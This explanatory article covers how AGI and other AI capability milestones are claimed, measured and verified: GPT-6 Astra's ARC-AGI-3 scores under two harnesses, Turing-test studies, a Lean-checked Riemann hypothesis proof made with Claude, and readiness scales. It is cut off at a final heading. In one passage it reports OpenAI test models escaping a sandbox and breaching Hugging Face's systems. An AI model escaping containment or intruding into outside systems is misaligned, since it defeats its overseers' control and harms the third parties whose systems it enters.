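# How societies recognise AI capability milestones, and how their readiness is judged

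## Capability, recognition and readiness

An AI system reaches a capability milestone when it can do a specified thing for the first time, such as win a game, pass a test or prove a theorem. The largest milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. There is no agreed test for it. OpenAI had expected AGI to come at a well-defined moment that everyone would recognise, but in September 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it had not come that way.

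OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Brockman closed the briefing with the words that Franzen's report uses as its title, *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), but his other remarks were more guarded. He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", a remark that Siegler repeats from another reporter in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* pointed out that the launch materials made no formal claim of AGI. Earlier in the year, in remarks that R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* covers, Brockman had put himself at "70 to 80% there". Within months he believed AGI had been reached, though he could not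 say on which day.

### Five things that people run together

Someone who says that AI "has reached" a milestone may mean any of five things, each of which can be true without the next. The capability may exist, in that some system can do the task, whether or not anyone has noticed. An independent tester may have verified it under stated conditions. It may be in wide use. A given group may have recognised it, which means that its members accept that it exists and show this in what they say or do. Institutions may be ready for it, which means that they can notice it, absorb it and respond to it without serious harm.

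An AI capability can exist before anyone has verified it. In July 2026 the public learned that OpenAI models under test had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Whatever skill that took, the models had it before any outside tester had confirmed it. The incident did not measure that skill, and how much the breach required is still open to argument. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, attributed the breach to incompetence and a badly built sandbox.

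A capability can be verified well before it is widely used. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how AI copes with unfamiliar problems, scored Astra independently at launch, when OpenAI was opening the model only to a limited set of organisations. Most paying customers had to wait some days. OpenAI planned a longer delay for Astra's strongest cybersecurity functions. It reserved them for a small group of trusted testers because it judged that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

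Wide use of an AI product does not mean that its users recognise what the newest version can do. *OpenAI总裁*, 卜's Chinese-language summary of an interview with Brockman, reports his figure that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week. In the same interview, he conceded that people who treat it as a replacement for a search engine may not feel the benefit of a more intelligent model.

Recognition without readiness is easiest to see in law. In *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, Constantin (2026) compared the US and EU checks that applied to Astra. The US review before release is voluntary, and the EU can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Officials in both places had accepted that such models deserve inspection, but neither the US nor the EU required it before release.

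Recognition can also come before most specialists think the capability exists. In a 2023 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford said that AGI had arrived, because that year's language models could perform tasks they had not been directly trained to do. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, said early in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that builds one briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said there was zero chance of 100,000 such agents building NVIDIA.

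The essay *AGI is not a milestone*, written after OpenAI released its o3 model, compares the expectation that AGI will arrive at a single moment with the Manhattan Project. The atomic bomb made a good milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and it quickly affected the war and world politics. The essay argues that general-purpose AI has neither property. No particular level of capability has special significance, and businesses need many further innovations before a capable model changes what they produce. Those innovations happen at the speed of people and organisations. On this view, people can date AGI only in retrospect, and a company's declaration that it has achieved AGI gives nobody a reason to act.

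That conclusion holds better for AGI than for narrower capabilities. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's cyber skills could reach the "critical" threshold in its preparedness framework. The company had defined that threshold in advance, specifically enough to trigger a decision. Reaching a narrow milestone like this can prompt people to act, even if reaching "general intelligence" never does.

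### Whose recognition, and what shows it

Groups differ in what they accept as a capability milestone and when they accept it. Specialists, who build AI systems or the tests for them, express their recognition mostly in published statements, which can be quite exact. The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that ARC Prize credited Astra with "meaningful progress towards generalisation" and in the same sentence declined to call it AGI. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made AGI a field of study, has been using Astra. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that it does only what he could do himself, but faster.

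Experts in other fields tend to judge AI from their own use of it. The economist Tyler Cowen said of o3 that if people know AGI when they see it, he had seen it. Such a statement is useful evidence of how the model performs on an economist's questions, but not of much else. A change in how a whole profession works would be stronger evidence.

Evidence about the public usually comes from surveys, because general use is a poor guide. Use for a specific purpose is a somewhat better one. Brockman says that 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. Presumably most of them think the answers are worth having, but the figure comes from the company and does not show how much people trust the answers.

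Officials can recognise a capability through a speech, a budget or a law. A law is the most demanding, because legislators have to state what they think the systems can do and impose duties on somebody. Laws are also slow to pass, and officials who have noticed a capability may disagree about the remedy, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that they have failed to notice it.

Spending spans all four groups and is easy to misread. Musser writes that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars of investment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, calls the premise that AGI is close a trillion-dollar bet, and thinks it is a bad one. Large investments reflect what investors expect a technology to become, and they can continue for years before the capability exists, or even if it never does.

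### How capability is measured

Evaluators mostly rely on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that different models can attempt. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, tests whether a model can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions; human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7 per cent under ARC Prize's standard conditions. At launch, OpenAI advertised a near-perfect score, far above what other leading models achieved in ordinary runs. Evaluators also measure the length of task a model can complete, ideally by the time a skilled person would need, because long tasks require a system to keep pursuing a goal through many decisions and corrections. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6 per cent of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7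 per cent at about 75. These are the machine's working times and do not convert directly into human hours. Evaluators can also use open problems, whose answers no model can have memorised because nobody knew them. Brockman has described a physicist who gave a model a problem he had worked on for some time and had a solution 12 hours later, but he named neither the physicist nor the problem, so outsiders cannot check the story. Axios reported that Astra helped improve a result on the gaps between prime numbers, which is the kind of claim mathematicians can examine.

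ARC Prize's score of 62.7 per cent for Astra came from the standard harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. With a different harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent on the same benchmark. The standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so that products from different companies compete on equal terms, while the other let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Both figures are accurate, and OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the higher one. Anyone comparing the model with its competitors needs the lower figure, while the higher one is closer to what a customer with OpenAI's own software might see.

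No benchmark of this sort settles whether a system is generally intelligent. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told ACS that ARC-AGI-3 measures one specific part of intelligence and that a single test for AGI will probably never exist. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A model could pass every exam and still not meet this definition. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang tied his September statement to any definition or test.

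Superintelligence goes a step further than AGI and means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Science Friday that AGI is human-level AI, while superintelligence is better than humans across the board. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, and politicians use "superintelligence" loosely for advanced AI in general. How many things a system can do is separate from how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, and the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

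### Where the idea of readiness comes from

The idea that a society can be "ready" for a technology comes from spacecraft planning. NASA researcher Stan Sadin conceived a scale of technology readiness in 1974. According to NASA, the scale had seven levels, which the agency did not formally define until 1989, and the agency adopted the current nine levels in the 1990s. Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from a basic principle at level 1 to full deployment at level 9. In *Technology Readiness Levels*, Mankins (1995) described their purpose as assessing how mature a technology is and letting planners compare maturity consistently between different types of technology.

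The TRL scale spread far beyond space. In *The Societal Readiness Thinking Tool*, Bernstein, Nielsen and colleagues (2022) list aviation and energy agencies, manufacturers and the European Commission among its users. They also describe offshoots that rate how well technologies fit together, whether people can operate them, or whether there is a market for them. They object that TRLs assess whether a technology will work and market scales assess whether anyone will want it, but neither assesses whether it will serve society's longer-term concerns acceptably. They also object to the assumption that technologies progress linearly from one level to the next.

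Innovation Fund Denmark, which invests public money in research, developed the societal readiness level (SRL) as a counterpart to the technology readiness level. The SRL assesses how far society has adapted to a proposed project, product or technology (Innovation Fund Denmark, 2019). The fund developed it because the government wants growth and jobs from the money, and one of the fund's staff told Science|Business that those come only if there are buyers at the end of the process.

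| SRL | What the project team has done |
|---|---|
| 1 | Identified the problem and society's readiness for a solution |
| 2 | Formulated the problem, a proposed solution and its likely impact; identified stakeholders |
| 3 | Begun testing the solution with stakeholders |
| 4 | Validated the problem through a pilot in a relevant setting |
| 5 | Validated the solution with stakeholders in the area |
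| 6 | Demonstrated the solution in a relevant setting and gathered feedback on its impact |
| 7 | Refined the project and retested where necessary |
| 8 | Completed the solution and a plan for societal adaptation |
| 9 | Proven the solution in a relevant setting |

Applicants with low scores remain eligible but must propose a realistic transition, and the lower the score, the better the plan has to be. *Bridging Social and Technical Sciences* goes further by matching each of its "societal embeddedness levels" to a cluster of TRLs. An assessor first establishes how mature the technology is, then checks whether it is as well embedded in society as it should be at that stage. The European Commission planned to try societal readiness levels in a limited number of research calls on climate, energy and mobility, according to Aarhus University's *Societal Readiness Level approach*.

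These scales are hard to apply to general-purpose AI. Each rates a single project, whose team can retest the product or write a better plan. OpenAI can plan for Astra as a product, but courts, schools, hospitals and tax offices will each encounter it separately, and no single applicant is responsible for all of them. Country readiness indices are meant to address this problem by rating whole states.

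"Readiness" is also ambiguous. TechEthos' *Societal Readiness Level*, a glossary entry from a European project on the ethics of new technologies, defines the term as how ready society is to accept an innovation. Acceptance differs from the ability to cope. One country's people may gladly adopt a technology that its regulators have no means of inspecting, while a warier country may have excellent regulators. The first country would rank higher in a survey of attitudes but lower in an audit of institutions.

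## Checking whether a milestone has been reached

To check a claimed milestone, evaluators start with an operational criterion, which is a test specified in enough detail that different judges would agree whether a system has met it. They then set the test conditions, run the test, have outsiders repeat or inspect it, and state what the result does not show. The criterion has to come before the result, because someone who chooses it afterwards can usually find one that the system meets or, if they are a sceptic, one that it misses.

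If the criterion is too loose, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the system passed. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. The proof passed checks in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of a proof. Mathematicians still argued over whether it answered the original question, according to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura. A criterion can also be incomplete. González (2025), in *MENTA v6*, announced a full Lean formalisation of a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers. Five minutes later another forum user quoted a line of the code labelled as a "stub", or placeholder, for the function at the centre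 of the hypothesis.

Undisclosed test conditions are harder to spot. People tend to discover them when a second tester runs the same model and gets a different score, perhaps because the first tester allowed more attempts or better tools.

Some claims fail the first time anyone tests them. On the Lean Zulip (2026), the Lean community's forum, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London recalled an earlier claim about Navier–Stokes, which had gained some credence from its author's past connection with the AI company DeepMind. Buzzard dismissed the claim on the first day, when the author posted Lean code that did not compile.

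Outside checking fails when the wrong people do it. In *Kumar Eswaran's proof of RH*, Fabricius (2021) told the Lean forum that an Indian expert committee had accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis after a year-long open review. A mathematician replied that the error in the proof had been well known for years. Martin Bridson, president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for solving the problem, told The Hindu (*‘Riemann Hypothesis’ remains open, clarifies math institute*) that he doubted the merit of the review and suggested that reporters ask why leading journals and specialists had not accepted the proof.

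Even a sound result can mislead when a headline omits the test conditions. Evaluators can address this by stating which claim the test supports and which similar claims it does not.

### The Turing test

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to discuss and proposed a game in its place. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden parties and must work out which is which. The hidden parties were at first a man and a woman, and Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Later testers have mostly used one person and one machine.

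Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making a correct identification after five minutes. He set no pass mark, but others turned his forecast into one, under which a machine passes if it fools 30 per cent of its judges. The University of Reading announced a pass on that basis in 2014, after a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at an event in London that it was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and patchy knowledge. Many AI researchers rejected the university's claim.

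Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran a much better test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They registered their design in advance and recruited almost 300 people, some students and the rest from an online panel. In each game an interrogator spent five minutes in two simultaneous text conversations, one with a person and one with an AI system, and then judged which was the human. Random guessing would give the machine a win rate of 50 per cent.

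| System | Told to adopt a persona? | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

The study included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could detect a machine at all. They usually detected it, but it did about as well as GPT-4o, which is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of intelligence.

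The persona prompt told the model to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without it, GPT-4.5 failed. Saying only that "GPT-4.5 passed" therefore omits a test condition that made a difference of 37 percentage points. Perfect imitation should produce a score of 50 per cent, so the 73 per cent is also odd. Interrogators evidently noticed some difference between the two parties but had the wrong idea of what a person sounds like. LLaMa's 56 per cent did not differ significantly from chance. That counts as a pass if the criterion is that interrogators cannot do better than guess, but it is weaker evidence because a small study can easily miss a real difference.

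The dispute over what a pass means is much older. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that a program could produce all the right replies by manipulating symbols without understanding any of them. Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an impossibly large table. It would pass, but almost nobody would call it intelligent. Turing had anticipated such objections and answered that people have no better evidence about one another's minds, so it would be unfair to hold machines to a higher standard.

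Jones and Bergen avoid much of this by claiming less. They treat the test as a measure of whether a machine can stand in for a person without the other party noticing. Their interrogators relied heavily on small talk and questions about feelings and opinions, so the result bears on online deception more than on reasoning. It also doesn't establish what would happen in a longer conversation. In 2002, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet on whether a machine would pass the test by 2029, and their rules have judges interview each candidate for two hours.

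### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize published two ARC-AGI-3 scores for Astra on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The higher-scoring run used context-management features, designed by OpenAI, that preserved the model's reasoning between moves. To calculate the scores, ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people need, and a system reaches 100 per cent only if it completes every game as efficiently as the human baseline.

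Memory matters a great deal under this scoring rule. Suppose a model works out on its fifth move that stepping on a red tile opens a door. If the harness then discards its reasoning, the model has to work this out again from whatever the harness still shows it, and may waste moves doing so. The same version of Astra could thus match human efficiency when the harness keeps its reasoning and fall well short when it doesn't.

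Astra's lower score is about twice the 30.16 per cent that ARC Prize had reported in July for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with OpenAI's memory software, but Claude Opus 5 ran without an equivalent from Anthropic, so comparing those two scores doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the models.

The higher score supports the claim that the whole system, Astra with OpenAI's context management, can play these games about as efficiently as people. It is arguably the fairer figure for comparison with humans, since the human players kept their memories between moves. The 37-point gap suggests that much of Astra's shortfall on the standard harness came from losing its earlier reasoning, and that the model could infer the rules well enough. These results do not show that the same set-up would do as well on unfamiliar tasks of another kind. Testing that would require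 freezing the set-up and running it on tasks that OpenAI had not seen when designing it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It states that, apart from the negative even integers, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2. There are infinitely many such points, so mathematicians need a proof and cannot establish the hypothesis by computing them one at a time.

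On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis with Claude, the company's AI model. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that he said a written version would be unreadable and described a machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) later reported that he had apologised for a joke about that figure.

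Lean checks proofs using two programs. A large one, the elaborator, translates what the author wrote into a minimal formal language. A much smaller one, the kernel, checks the translation step by step and rejects anything that does not follow from Lean's axioms or from results already proved. The kernel applies the same checks whether a step came from a mathematician or a language model. Claude may have made thousands of mistakes while working on the proof, but none of them could remain in a proof that a sound kernel accepts.

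Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any proof that someone calls "verified in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* relays them with the answers for Alpöge's proof:

- Is the statement the right one? Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. It fits on one line, and he did not write it.
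- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file. An isolated rebuild at MIT matched it byte for byte.
- Does it prove exactly that statement? A tool called comparator confirmed that it does, which rules out an easier theorem under the same name.
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean? Every kernel that the checkers tried accepted the proof, which relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

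Lean has had bugs, so the checkers used several kernels, the programs that verify proofs. Programmers have written kernels in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another (*Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Hindustan Times).

The Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement on 21 November, one day after the release. The Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed it, as did the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes it at length. The communities certify both the theorem's statement and its proof, and express "full confidence" that the proof is correct. The checkers worked from an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not reach the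 checking programs. Two of those programs, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of his own checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that a kernel called nanoda took about 28 minutes to run and con-leche just over three. Another checker, lean4lean, stopped on five of the 175,187 files when it reached a limit on computing steps, then passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. The Russian-language report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) noted that on 22 November his log still listed some checks as unfinished, including a replay of the whole export in Lean's official kernel. Listing unfinished checks openly is a good sign, because readers can see how far the certification goes. The Lean FRO plans to make such outside rechecking a routine command for every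 user.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. That is about right for the logic, but no program can confirm that the code states what Riemann meant, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the definition and whatever it depends on. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, made this point on the day of the release, though he also said he was 98 or 99 per cent certain that the proof was correct. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* reproduces his remarks. Hindustan Times had expected the review of the statement and its assumptions to take weeks. It took a day, presumably in large part because the definition was short and older than the proof.

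Human referees may be unable to fully verify a very long proof. According to Xataka, in 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres. After four years, a panel of twelve referees would say only that they were 99 per cent sure of it. In 2003, Hales announced a project to check the proof by machine, and he finished it in 2014.

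The joint statement covers the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's checks also covered a generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to zeta, but not the broader conjectures about other L-functions. Alpöge expects his method to extend further, but this is not yet confirmed.

Certification also does not supply an explanation. Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objects that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof does not answer it (Quanta Magazine, cited in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the computer checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the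 Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has since released a draft guide to the methods. These complaints are fair, but they concern what mathematicians want from a proof and give no reason to doubt the theorem.

Claude's share of the work is the part of the milestone that matters most for judging AI, and it has been checked the least. Lean can certify a theorem, but not who found the proof. The evidence for Claude's share is Alpöge's own account. He chose the approach, starting from a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler analogue of the problem. He replaced a technique that does not work for whole numbers with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He used an internal version of the model, and menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann* points out that the documents contain no procedure that a member of the public could repeat with a subscription.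 The evidence is very strong that a proof exists and fairly good that Claude contributed a great deal to it. It does not show that Claude could have found the proof without a specialist's guidance, and outsiders would need the working records or a new problem to test that.

The Clay Mathematics Institute applies a slower criterion. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), it considers an award only after a proof has been published in a qualifying outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians generally accept the proof. The institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November, according to the same article. By December no journal had published a complete human-readable account. Bridson said that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute had not decided what to do, according to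 The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* The delay is therefore poor evidence of doubt about the proof. The institute also has to decide who deserves credit, which a proof checker cannot determine.

### The OECD's AI Capability Indicators

An education ministry planning a curriculum can do little with a verification log or a pair of ARC-AGI-3 scores. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies, tried to translate such results into levels that officials can understand. *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) divides human ability into nine domains and rates AI from 1 to 5 in each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI performs as well as humans across the domain. More than 50 experts, including computer scientists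 and psychologists, worked on the scales over five years.

| Domain | Rating published in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Language | 3 |
| Social interaction | 2 |
| Problem solving | 2 |
| Creativity | 3 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 |
| Vision | 3 |
| Manipulation (handling objects) | 2 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 |

Each level has a written description, which the experts matched to benchmark results where suitable ones existed. For language, they placed the leading chatbots of 2024 at level 3 because the chatbots handled meaning well across text, speech and images. They did not rate them higher because the chatbots still invented facts and struggled with analytical reasoning. A reader who disagrees with the rating can see which part of the description is in dispute, which is harder with only a benchmark score.

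The ratings depend a good deal on the experts' judgement, especially in domains with few good benchmarks, such as social interaction. The levels only rank performance, and the distance from 2 to 3 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5, so an average across the nine domains would mean very little. A single rating also hides differences in ability within a domain, which are considerable in current AI.

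The most serious limitation for an official who consults the table now is that it is out of date. The 2025 ratings describe systems from late 2024, before either Astra or the version of Claude that Alpöge used. The OECD presented the indicators as a beta version and planned to update them. Even an up-to-date rating for problem solving would not necessarily rise sharply because of the Riemann proof. The levels describe what AI does reliably across a whole domain, and one theorem, proved with a specialist choosing the approach, is little evidence of that reliability.

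## Deciding whether general AI has arrived

The OECD's experts could rate AI in nine domains without deciding whether it was generally intelligent, but forecasters and business partners have sometimes needed a yes-or-no answer. Since AGI has no agreed test, they have tried a checklist of tasks, a graded scale, a vote of experts and a contract. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind the claims of September 2026, is the obvious system to apply these methods to.

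Whether general AI has arrived depends heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive to differences over what the term means. Surveys of experts have often used "high-level machine intelligence", which can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on most economically valuable work, and the company has also spoken of systems "generally smarter than humans". In ACS's report, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant and what the systems would be smarter at. She also objected that economic value depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If pay for care work rose sharply, for example, a system that can't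 do it would fall further short of the charter's definition, even though its abilities hadn't changed.

### A checklist of tasks

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has run a checklist question since 2020. It now calls the target "weakly general AI". Under the rules in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an earlier version of the question, a single system must be able to:

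- pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award;
- score at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

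The system must also be "unified", meaning for instance that it can explain its SAT answers or describe the game while playing. This rules out a combination of four specialised programs. The question is settled by either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers that their system meets the criteria. If people contest the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it.

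There is no verdict on whether Astra meets this checklist, and Metaculus still listed the question as open in late October 2026. Astra's reported scores in research mathematics suggest it would easily pass the SAT section, but outsiders cannot easily check how many SAT exams OpenAI used in training. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest it could plausibly learn an old Atari game, though someone would still have to demonstrate this. For the Turing test, AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Brockman's personal view that AGI has arrived doesn't count as a developer's statement, because it was not about these four tasks.

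At that point Metaculus showed a median forecast of 3 September 2027 for a weakly general system, from about 1,800 forecasters. A year earlier the median on the same question, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had been 17 October 2027. The median moved by only six weeks in a year that included Astra's launch. Some forecasters may be predicting when anyone will bother to run the tests. The forecast range began on 23 September 2026, which had already passed. This is possible because the question resolves to the date when somebody first publicly described the system's capabilities, even if the judges accept them much later.

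Metaculus also asks when the "first general" AI system will be devised, and the median forecast was November 2030. A copy of the rules, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, starts with a two-hour Turing test in which judges are told to ask difficult questions and participants can exchange images and audio. Jones and Bergen's result for GPT-4.5 comes from a five-minute test, so it tells us little about how a system would do in this longer one.

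Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote a checklist of ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence that an AI system's intelligence is general. The consultancy Forrester objects in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that several of the ten look more like superintelligence. A checklist lets people check whether a system meets a stated standard for "general", but whoever writes it still has to decide how demanding that standard should be.

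### Graded scales

A scale avoids the need for a single pass mark. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented one, the Levels of AGI, in 2023, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces it. Level 0 is no AI. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better. The next three levels, "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso", require a system to reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. A superhuman system, at level 5, outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so the chess computer Deep Blue counts as a virtuoso at one task without being general.

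Astra is clearly on the general side of this scale, but its performance level is harder to determine. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3's levels. That would suggest at least "competent" performance at those games, if the human testers were typical of skilled adults. A general rating would need similar comparisons across a wide range of tasks, and people would still have to decide which performance level counts as the arrival of AGI. Forrester says AGI has arrived at a barely competent level, but someone who reserves the term for expert performance could accept all of Forrester's facts and still disagree.

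Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues built a more exact measure in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They borrowed the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from decades of test results, and adapted human tests to AI. An AI's total score is the sum of its scores in ten domains, each worth up to 10 percentage points.

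| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

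GPT-5 scored full marks in two domains and zero in another. This unevenness matters more than the total, because a system that scored zero for memory storage and full marks for everything else would reach 90 per cent but be unable to retain what it learned. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging AGI claims, interprets the standard as requiring parity in every domain, so the models in the 2025 study fail it. It also warns that a century of testing people does not show that the adapted questions measure the same ability in machines.

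The study predates Astra and doesn't score it. Its score would probably depend on what the examiners allowed as memory. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer suggested that AGI requires continuous learning and wondered whether a model that writes notes for itself qualifies. Brockman thought the mechanism was a detail and that what matters is whether the system can learn from its user and adapt. He said that notes in a "scratchpad" had gone much further than anyone would reasonably have expected. Examiners who agreed could let Astra keep notes between sessions, which might raise its memory score a good deal. People use notes too, but psychologists don't usually allow them in memory tests. Examiners who required a lasting change in the model itself might still give Astra zero.

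### A vote of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and experienced forecasters, has posed a question about AGI whose answer depends on whether a majority of its expert panel agrees that AGI exists. With this method, nobody has to write a list of tasks that may look trivial in five years, and the experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers.

The drawback of such a vote is that it measures experts' recognition of general AI rather than the capability itself, and each voter may define general AI differently. Forecasting the vote means predicting what experts will say as well as what AI will do, so someone who forecasts a late date may expect slow progress, a demanding definition or stubborn experts.

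Individual statements about Astra are a poor substitute for a panel vote. Reporters chose whom to ask, so the answers cannot show how a majority would vote. Walsh told ACS that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that the evidence was not there yet. In October, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, put AGI two or three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Johnson doesn't believe that Astra is AGI, but her vote would be difficult to count because her reason is that the term has no definition stable enough to judge it by.

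### A contract

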